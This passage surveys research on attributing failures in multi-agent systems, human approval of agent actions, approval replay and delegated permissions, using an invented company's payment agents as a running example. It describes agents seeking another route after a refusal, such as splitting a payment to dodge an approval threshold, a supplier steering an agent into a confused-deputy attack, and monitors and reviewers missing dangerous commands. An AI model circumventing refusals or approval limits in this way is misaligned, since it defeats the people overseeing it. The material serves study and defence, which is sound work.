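The 2025 average gives the two kinds of system equal weight, whereas Deng and colleagues pool all the logs, so the comparison between years is approximate. The comparison within 2026 is cleaner, and there GLM-5.2 did far better with DeFA than when it read the whole log. When the researchers removed the links between errors and their effects but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. DeFA's advantage almost disappears if an investigator needs only the approximate location. It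 came within three steps of the cause in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for reading the log all at once.

The result for long logs is more relevant to the invented company, whose agents had reached step 212. At 17.2% accuracy, DeFA would name the wrong step about five times out of six, and the logs in that test had at most 130 steps, far fewer than the company's.

Who&When Pro is easier partly because its logs are shorter. Its errors are also planted, and may stand out more than natural ones. To plant an error, as *Aegis* (2025) describes, researchers take a successful run, corrupt an agent's input or output, and keep the result only if the run then fails, so they know the cause without asking an annotator. The benchmark's files can also reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove that information. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because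 attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

A single method's accuracy also varies widely between collections. *ReCast* (2026), which learns representations that separate causes from other steps, ranked the right step first in 84% of cases on one collection. On another, TraceElephant, it did so in 36% of cases for one agent system and 27% for a second. The right step was among its top five candidates in 78% of the first system's cases, so a list of five steps could save an investigator a lot of reading, even though the top candidate is usually wrong.

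*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-Agent, a system that tries to reconstruct the whole chain of errors. It distinguishes anomalies, which are odd but harmless, from errors and failures. If A opened the same invoice twice, that would be an anomaly. Misreading the account number would be an error, and leaving the supplier unpaid would be the failure. CEG-Agent then draws arrows from each error to the errors and failures it caused.

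Its best score was 51.6 out of 100 when similar descriptions counted as a match, and 20.5 when types and positions had to match exactly. It scored only 2.0 on exact links from one error to the next. These scores cover whole graphs, so they can't be compared with DeFA's. AI agents also wrote the reference graphs, and the researchers kept only the 100 of 150 cases on which two agents agreed, which may have removed the hardest ones. The reference graphs scored 71.5 for similarity to graphs drawn by human experts.

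Yang and colleagues also had an agent retry the failed tasks. Of 36 customer-service cases, 28 succeeded when the agent received a note with no information about the error, 29 when it received a list of the errors behind the failure, and 33 when it received a hint that named the failure. Since most of these runs would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, one successful rerun after correcting a step is weak evidence that the step was decisive.

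### Do people agree on the cause?

A method can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to score it. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. The paper measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of annotators who agreed, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *κ* was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming runs, which averaged 120. With so many steps to choose from, chance agreement is probably small, so two annotators would have picked the same step in roughly two-thirds of the programming runs.

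Some failures may have no decisive step, at least by Naagarajan and Streif's definition. They examined 596 failed runs in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. For each run, a program searched for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. It found one in 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible.

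When an agent gives up, the failure label by convention goes on the step where it gave up, usually near the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the record, was therefore right 67–96% of the time in Naagarajan and Streif's tests. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule of this kind from every reported score. If always naming the last step scored 85%, a method with 90% accuracy would get credit for only five percentage points. After this correction, several published methods keep a clear advantage on other collections, but the methods tested on runs where the agent gave up show none.

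### A test of better records

DeFA and CEG-Agent have to infer which earlier information a step used. The transfer records that Shah and Kathrotia propose would state many of these links directly. Who&When and TRAIL can't show how much this helps, because their logs lack the necessary fields. Shah and Kathrotia therefore used their 240 scripted runs. The 120 harmless ones included approved sensitive actions, summaries, hand-offs and clean rollbacks. The 120 faulty ones included 20 runs with each of six kinds of planted fault:

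| Planted fault | What it might look like at the invented company |
|---|---|
| Outside instruction with a forged source | An email passes for an entry in the supplier register |
| Constraint lost in compaction | A summary omits "don't pay this supplier yet" |
| Memory with too much authority | A supplier's claim becomes a company rule |
| Approval reused after a rollback | One approval releases two payments |
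| Incomplete rollback | The model's server keeps the cancelled steps |
| Breach of permissions or data labels in a hand-off | B receives powers that A didn't have |

They then compared what an investigator could learn from different records:

| Record | Faults detected | False alarms | Causing step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's lifecycle traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
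| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle traces produced false alarms for the same reason as the AgentDojo runs: they contained no lasting record of approvals. The full records located the cause of 118 of the 120 faults. To find out which fields mattered, Shah and Kathrotia removed one group at a time:

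| Fields removed | Causing step located | Faults no longer located |
|---|---|---|
| Origins and labels of inputs and outputs | 48.3% | 60 |
| Approvals and links to the server's cache | 65.0% | 40 |
| Comparison of text before and after rewriting | 83.3% | 18 |

The losses in the last column add up to 118. With 20 faults of each kind, they appear to be all the faults of three kinds, all the faults of two others, and the 18 compaction faults that the full records could locate. We would expect this pattern if each kind of fault was visible in only one group of fields. This is good evidence that the fields work as Shah and Kathrotia designed them to.

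It is much weaker evidence about failures in general, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records meant to detect them, and they used no live model workload. A's misread account number is not one of the six kinds, and the standard checks on the hand-off would miss it, just as they missed the purchasing manager's instruction. An investigator could still trace the number back to the invoice, but would have to think to compare the two.

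### When a tool returns the wrong data

In a silent tool failure, a tool returns plausible but wrong data and reports no error. Suppose a supplier has moved to account 902, but a fault in the register makes it return the old number, 417. A copies the number correctly and B pays. The bank accepts the money because the old account is still open. The record shows a trusted source and a successful call at every step.

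Researchers study such cases through fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and observing how the agents respond. The ToolMaze benchmark makes tools fail temporarily or permanently, with or without an error message. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the agents' ability to recover fell most when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because the agents trusted the data. MAS-FIRE alters prompts, rewrites agents' responses and reroutes their messages. More capable models did not consistently withstand these faults better. In other experiments that Shah and Kathrotia cite, faults spread more in longer chains of agents, and retrying repeated the same errors. At the company, a second lookup in the faulty register would return 417 again.

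Attribution also can't begin until someone knows that a run has failed. Naagarajan and Streif use "silent failure" for a different problem, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without raising an error. They asked a language model to judge whether runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Its confidence in those verdicts distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. A monitor that measured how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs did better. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time. The monitor needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

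The counterfactual test fits this case badly even after the supplier complains, because it covers only the agents' actions and the wrong number came from the register. An investigator could blame A for trusting the register, but A had no reason to doubt it, and the company had told A to use it.

A saved copy of the tool's reply would at least show that A received 417 and didn't invent it, so the investigator could look for the fault in the register. Intermediate records also help in programming. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of software repairs that passed their tests but left a security weakness. In that study, the problem rarely began at the edit, and judges agreed least about where it began when the trace kept only the final file.

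### The cause and the person responsible

Shah and Kathrotia distinguish the technical cause of a failure from legal or organisational responsibility. Suppose the record proves that A misread the account number at step 2. The finance director may have decided months earlier that B could pay without checking the register, and an engineer may have chosen A although it had misread similar invoices in testing. Either might reasonably have to answer for the missing £4,000. Neither decision is a step in Tuesday's run, so a method that only chooses among that run's steps can't identify either one.

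## Does a human who approves actions oversee the agent?

At the invented company, the finance manager has to approve every payment above £5,000. If she approves a £6,000 payment to the wrong account, the trace will contain her name, and it will look as if a person had checked the payment. But she may have seen only a supplier's name and an amount for three seconds.

### Four forms of oversight

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that give the human quite different powers:

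| Form | At the invented company | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Model B waits while the manager approves or refuses one payment | That payment |
| Approval of a plan | The manager approves a list of the day's payments, and B works through it | Errors visible in the plan, but not later departures from it |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | B pays without asking while an employee watches and can halt it | Whatever hasn't happened by the time she reacts |
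| Review afterwards | An accountant checks Tuesday's payments on Wednesday | A repeat of the error |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a product whose agent operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer.

A human supervisor can approve an agent's actions simply by not objecting. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people oversaw a web agent by watching a playback of its work. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, so anyone who stopped paying attention approved everything that followed.

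In any of these forms, the manager needs the relevant information, which for a payment includes where the account number came from and whether anyone has disputed the invoice. Programming agents often show the user only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information.

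She also needs the time to read the information and the competence to judge it. If she refuses a payment, B must not be able to make it another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the manager refuses a £6,000 payment, B might try two payments of £3,000, neither of which needs approval. The harness should therefore record her refusal against the invoice as well as the individual request.

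Finally, the human must still be able to stop the action. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone noticed. Someone with the power to interrupt the agent could have shortened the exposure, but could not have undone the disclosure of any data already read.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Users may still be reading the requests, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

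Many users also turn approval off, partly or entirely. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Some of these users may have moved from approving actions to supervising the agent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but not how much they missed.

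Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than the rest. The reason can't be determined from the survey, and heavier users may simply be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve quickly. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* attributed repeated approval to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver, so it may be a mistake for a tool to treat a hundred approvals as a sign of growing trust.

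### What people catch when they supervise

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. The idea is decades older than language models. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in.

Three experiments from 2026 tested people working with current kinds of agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the visible checks didn't reveal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection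 Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Experiment | What people had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 people | One dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people | A hidden error, in 71 tasks | 39.4% |
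| Yan, the 34 people who approved every action | Seven actions outside the task | 59.6% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed so much. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

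In Yan's experiment, approving an action wasn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. They stopped about 68% of the other actions, but still let the assistant read private messages in 12 of 34 cases.

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were usually confident even when they missed the error, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. People who caught the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Skill with Python helped, but experience with AI agents didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

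A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. With so few cases, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

A better view of the agent's work may not be enough. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for three everyday web tasks, and 16 of 31 completed attempts ended in an error. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The finance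 manager could make the same mistake if B showed her a tidy list of checks and one of them had compared the account number with the wrong supplier's record.

### One approval, two payments

Even when the manager approves carefully, the agent can release more money than the manager intended, because the approval is part of the run's state and a crash can leave that state wrong.

Suppose the manager approves one payment of £6,000 at 16:50 on Tuesday, and her approval is valid until Friday. The harness issues a single-use token, a code that the payment service accepts only once. The bank pays, but the harness crashes before it receives the confirmation. On Wednesday morning it restarts from a checkpoint taken just after the approval. B's restored context includes the approval but no record of the payment, so B requests the payment again. The harness finds the approval and issues a new token,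 and the bank pays another £6,000. The daily limit of £10,000 doesn't block the second payment, because the counter reset at midnight.

The payment service accepted each token only once, yet one approval released £12,000. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, the study that Shah and Kathrotia cite for this fault, call it semantic replay. To find out how readily agents repeat a request, they gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of the first attempt uncertain in one of four ways:

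| What happened after the first request | Runs in which the agent made an equivalent request |
|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

Overall, agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The researchers created the uncertainty in every run, so this isn't the rate in ordinary work. A repeat also isn't necessarily an error by the agent, because B would have to try again if the first payment had failed. The company needs a way to let B retry without giving it a second permission.

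Xu and colleagues propose keeping a lasting record of each approval. For this payment, the record would contain:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay £6,000 to this supplier, account 417, for invoice 40 |
| Confirmation | The finance manager's decision at 16:50, with its own identifier |
| Permitted uses | 1 |
| Validity | From Tuesday 16:50 to Friday 17:00 |
| Where it applies | Model B, this task, this version of the payment rules |
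| Status | Issued, prepared or committed |

Their system, CapLease, uses the record in three steps:

1. When B requests the payment, the harness looks for a record of this action and this confirmation. If one exists, the harness returns it and doesn't create another.
2. Before contacting the bank, the harness changes the status from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step, so two copies of B can't both go ahead. It also calculates an idempotency key from the record's identifier, the number of the use and the tool.
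3. When the bank returns a receipt with the same key, the harness changes the status to "committed".

On Wednesday the record says "prepared", so the harness sends the request again with the same key and the bank doesn't pay twice. Because the key comes from the approval, it stays the same however B words its request. If *b* is the number of permitted uses, the system maintains:

payments made ≤ payments started ≤ permissions issued ≤ *b*

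The first inequality holds only if the bank supports idempotency keys. Without them, someone has to check with the bank before the harness tries again.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with four existing authorisation systems on 282 test workflows. All four granted a new permission every time a request was repeated, while CapLease never did. An ordinary server that kept the same record did equally well, so the company doesn't need a special token. But the record depends on tools being described correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of their 9,584 security cases ended unsafely.

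The system has to store an approval's scope, expiry and number of uses outside the prompt, because text in the context can't enforce them. A summary may keep "the manager approved the payment" but omit the amount or the deadline. A rollback can restore the context from before the payment, so the approval appears unused again. Two agents can read the same sentence and each conclude that one payment remains. An attacker can write "already approved" in an email.

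A permission can also be too broad from the start. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of each call by default. In such a framework, permission to use the payment tool covers account 902 as well as account 417.

CapLease doesn't prevent the manager from approving the same payment twice. If the harness restarted from a checkpoint taken before 16:50, B would ask her again, and a second approval would count as a new confirmation with its own permitted use. The request on her screen should therefore show any earlier approval for the same invoice.

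### 293 reviews a day

Suppose the company has 1,000 harmless runs a day and sends every alarm to a person. The general rules had a 29.3% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo, whose runs contain no approvals. At that rate, the company would have 293 false alarms to review each day. At five minutes each, they would take 24 hours and 25 minutes, slightly more than three people could cover in eight hours without a break. Reviewing real attacks would take additional time.

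A single reviewer would have about 98 seconds for each alarm. To give her the full five minutes, the company would have to cut alarms to 96 a day, a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

The reviewer's own misses matter just as much. If the monitor flags 70.1% of attacks and the reviewer recognises a share *r* of those, together they stop 0.701 × *r* of all attacks. That is less than 10% with Anthropic's figure of 13.6% for *r*, and about 42% with the 59.6% from Yan's experiment. These rates come from different tasks, so the results are only illustrations, but they show that even a good monitor stops few attacks if the reviewer approves almost everything.

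*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that adding reviews can even reduce safety. It compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds and, by the three-hundredth, is primed to keep clicking "approve". The second might well miss an attack that the first would catch. The study relies on modelling rather than an experiment with people, but its assumption fits both the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers and experience in cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout.

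Fewer requests don't guarantee stricter decisions, however. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task to people, who approved 46% of them, compared with 40% when people decided on all 18 requests. The sessions lasted about ten minutes, which is too short to reveal much fatigue, so this is weak evidence about someone who approves payments all day.

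### Should approval before each action go?

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced human approval of each action with auto mode as the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides whether each action may proceed.

The best evidence for the change comes from the same experiment with 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that it had allowed. Letting either one block a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

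Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions, and a model graded the harm.

People also tend to turn approval off when they find it tiresome, and the agent then acts with no check. An imperfect classifier is clearly better than that.

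Human approval is most worth keeping where an action can't be undone. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier in Anthropic's earlier post missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, the user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change to a program, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the program's history. A similar classifier at the invented company might treat "sort out this supplier's invoices" as consent to a £6,000 payment.

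A person may also know things that no record contains, such as the supplier's admission by phone that the invoice was wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its earlier post says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review".

Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests, so asking less often can't be the whole solution. For a payment above £5,000, the manager's screen could show the account number beside the one in the company's register, where the number came from, and whether the bank can reverse the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that vendors show in each request whether the user could recover from the action. On this evidence, the company should keep the manager's approval for large payments, redesign the request,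 and add an automatic check, but it has little reason to ask her before B opens an invoice.

### Grading, sampling and automated first review

Grading actions by risk lets harmless ones pass freely, so people or models check only the rest. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check, and edit files inside the project, where a user can see and reverse the changes. Commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. This approach depends on grading actions correctly. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a rule forbade one kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered.

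A sandbox can further reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent can act freely inside it. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), sandboxing cut requests by 84% in Claude Code, a programming agent. It is less useful for actions such as payments, which have to leave the sandbox to have any effect.

The third version of Yan's experiment suggests that people who write standing rules, another possible way to avoid repeated decisions, aren't necessarily better protected by them. Thirty-five people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Together with their rules, they stopped 39.6% of the actions outside the task, compared with 59.6% among people who were asked about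 every action. They personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, and the experiment can't show why they approved more.

Automated first review has the most evidence behind it, although much of that evidence comes from the company that sells it. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower model then reconsiders what the filter blocked. This brings the false-alarm rate down to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. That rate is per action, whereas the 29.3% on AgentDojo is per run. If a run contained 100 checked actions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

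1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

So about a third of such runs would still have a false alarm, but hardly any would need a person to intervene. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. The harness prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

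The case for sampling rests more on precedent than on experiments with agents. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that cybersecurity teams learned to log, for example, one data packet in a thousand. Reviewing 50 of its 1,000 daily runs would take the company a little over four hours. Any one bad run would have a 5% chance of being reviewed, usually after the money had been sent. Even if all 50 were fine, the true share of bad runs could plausibly be as high as 6%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a payment, though it works better for finding out, over several weeks, what the automatic check lets through.

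The company can also test its human approvers with the method from Anthropic's experiment. The harness could occasionally show the finance manager a fake payment request with a wrong account number and record whether she approves it, without ever sending the request to the bank.

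## Who answers for what the agents did?

The finance manager who approves a payment helps determine where the money goes, but so do others, including the firm that trained the models, the vendor that runs the harness, and whoever let model B pay without checking the supplier register.

### One payment and four questions

Suppose the invented company rents its agents. A developer trained models A and B, and a platform vendor runs the harness as a service. A misreads the account number on a £6,000 invoice. B sends the payment for approval because it is above £5,000. An employee in accounts approves it, and the money goes to a stranger who won't return it.

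"Who was responsible?" could mean any of four questions:

| Question | Answer in this case | What can obscure it |
|---|---|---|
| Which component acted? | B paid, using a number that A had misread | Several programs share B's login at the bank |
| Who authorised it? | The employee who approved the request | She had no authority over payments of that size |
| Who could have stopped it? | The employee, the company or the vendor, by comparing the number with the register | The company never named an owner for the system |
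| Who bears the loss? | The company, unless a contract or a court shifts it | The vendor holds the logs that would show whether it was at fault |

With a shared login, the bank's statement shows only that "payments" sent £6,000. The company can't tell from the statement whether B, an old script or a member of staff made the payment. Giving each agent its own login would be an easy fix.

Split logs are harder to fix. The vendor has the record of A reading the invoice, the company has the approval, and the bank has the payment. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same difficulty at a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Even if that bank pays to log everything, the data are spread across firms that don't share them. The invented company would need a common trace identifier and a contract that lets it see the vendor's logs. The identifier is useless if the vendor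 deletes those logs after 30 days and the supplier complains after six weeks.

No one was responsible for testing how often A misreads numbers, which is a management problem. The finance director bought the system, the IT department configured it and the accounts department uses it, so each could reasonably have expected another to do the testing.

The employee's approval may be the weakest part of the chain. Suppose her own limit is £5,000 and her supervisor has told her to clear the queue by five o'clock. The record shows that a person approved the payment, but she had no authority to commit the company to it and little freedom to refuse. Disciplining her would also leave A's misreadings and the missing register check uncorrected.

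### Linking an agent to a person

An agent identity is a verifiable record of which agent is acting and on whose behalf. In a typical design, the company would create and use one as follows:

1. It registers B, with the versions of its model and harness and the name of the employee who owns it.
2. The harness receives a private key, which it keeps outside the model's context. Anyone can look up the matching public key.
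3. The finance manager uses her own private key to sign a permission that names B, the payment and an expiry time.
4. B's harness signs the payment request and attaches the permission.
5. The payment service uses the public keys to check both signatures, then signs a receipt.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show which of several people sharing the key signed, or whether the signer read the request. Identity alone is weaker evidence, since B's registered name shows who owns B but not who wanted this payment.

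Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system that links each agent to a verified person or organisation. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the link, and an investigator must legally compel both to identify the owner. This protects owners from casual surveillance, but a firm harmed by an unknown agent might have to wait for two legal procedures to learn who owns the agent.

AEGIS holds risky tool calls for human approval and stores each decision in a signed, hash-chained log. It records tool calls but not compaction, so the log could prove that the manager approved a payment, but not that a summary had already dropped her colleague's instruction to withhold it.

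### Permissions that can only narrow

A permission should never grow when one agent passes it to another. Suppose the finance manager lets A arrange routine payments, and A delegates one of them to B:

| Holder | Payees | Limit per payment | Total | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Any registered supplier | £20,000 | £50,000 a day | When she leaves the post |
| Model A | Any registered supplier | £5,000 | £30,000 today | Tuesday, 18:00 |
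| Model B | One supplier, account 417 | £4,000 | £4,000 | Tuesday, 17:00 |

If *P* is the set of actions that each holder may take, the rule is:

*P*(B) ⊆ *P*(A) ⊆ *P*(manager)

The harness can check this without a model by comparing the rows field by field. If A tried to give B a £6,000 limit, the harness would refuse, and A would have to ask the manager.

But comparing sets of permissions can't enforce a limit on a total. If A may spend £30,000, it could give each of three copies of B the right to spend £30,000. Each permission would be no wider than A's, but together the copies could spend £90,000. The harness must also keep a running total of what A has handed out and what it has spent itself, and ensure that this never exceeds £30,000. So even a system of narrowing permissions needs a stateful monitor.

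An agent can also use another's authority by asking it to act. Suppose a third agent, C, answers suppliers' emails and isn't allowed to arrange payments. A supplier persuades C to ask B for money. If the harness checks only what B may do, C can in effect make payments. Security engineers call B a confused deputy. One remedy is to allow an action only if both the requesting agent and the acting agent have permission to bring it about. Shah and Kathrotia cite SEAgent, which tracks information flow between agents and tools and blocked a multi-agent version of this attack.

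Permissions also have to change when the user changes her mind. If the manager approves three payments and then withdraws one, revoking every permission would stop two legitimate payments. A method that Shah and Kathrotia cite records which part of an instruction each permission depends on, so the harness can revoke only the permissions affected by the change. The method improved both safety and task success with three language models on two tasks.

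A chain of permissions can narrow correctly at every hand-off and still end in an unauthorised payment if the employee who started it had no authority to approve £6,000. The company therefore needs a current list of who may approve what, and the payment service has to check the first signature against it.

### Can responsibility always be divided?

Shah and Kathrotia warn that technical records may not be enough, citing a theorem about teams of people and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, represent such a team as a causal model, a set of equations showing how each participant's action depends on the others' and how the actions produce an outcome. They then try to give every participant a share of the responsibility while meeting four requirements:

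| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only a participant whose action affected the chance of the outcome may have a share |
| Foreseeability | A participant's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given their action and what they knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant has a share above some fixed minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% |

The theorem concerns loops that contain both people and AI agents. At the company, A's cases influence B, B's requests influence the manager, and the manager's decisions could influence how A prepares later cases.

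Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the chance that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of its beliefs that the supervisor's own beliefs don't reveal. They multiply the two scores and take the lowest product in the loop, Λ. They argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. With *n* participants, the foreseeability requirement limits the total to:

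sum of shares ≤ *n*(1 − Λ)

Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is above 1 − 1/*n*. For the manager, A and B, *n* is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67. Suppose A scores 0.9 and 0.8, a product of 0.72, and B's product is higher, so Λ is 0.72. Each participant's share is then at most 28%. The three shares add up to at most 84%, which leaves at least 16% that belongs to nobody.

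The company would have to reduce the agents' autonomy, leave the 16% unassigned, or assign it to someone who didn't cause the outcome or couldn't foresee it. A company that names a powerless employee as the "human in the loop" has in effect chosen the last option.

Real deployments plausibly contain this loop, because agents often react to a refusal by trying another route. Without a loop, the theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review every AI output before acting, while the systems receive no feedback within the same decision.

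The threshold is much less plausible. For a product to exceed 0.67, both scores must exceed 0.67, so more than two-thirds of each agent's actions would have to be ones its supervisor would hardly ever choose. A company would probably switch off a payment agent that behaved like this. Tibebu and Shemtaga also treat executive autonomy as the share of actions that come from the agent's own policy instead of its instructions. This differs from the share its supervisor would hardly ever choose, because an agent can decide for itself to do what its supervisor would have done.

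In their invented hospital, Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67. In their invented trading firm it is 0.621, and they have to raise the agents' autonomy to produce a case above the threshold. Measurement error could also matter in close cases. If each score could be wrong by 0.05, the product could be wrong by about 0.1, and nobody could tell whether the trading firm was above the threshold.

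The foreseeability requirement causes a more basic problem. Suppose a clerk working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a payment to the wrong account. If she does, she can bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility under this requirement, even though nobody else took part. The requirements therefore conflict even for a rare accident that involves no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a fair division exists below the threshold avoids this by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 100%. Courts don't usually limit responsibility this way. A person who could foresee a kind of harm may answer for all of it, even if it was unlikely on that occasion.

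The model also leaves out people who matter at the company. The theorem uses outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so the developer, the vendor and the finance director who removed the register check months earlier get no share. A and B can each have a share, although neither can pay compensation or lose a job.

Shah and Kathrotia report that audits and oversight can't restore the four requirements without restricting autonomy. This is true in the model, partly because of how autonomy is defined. If better records let the manager see what B believes, B's epistemic autonomy falls, which Tibebu and Shemtaga count as a reduction in autonomy. A company can get the benefit of better records without giving B fewer tasks.

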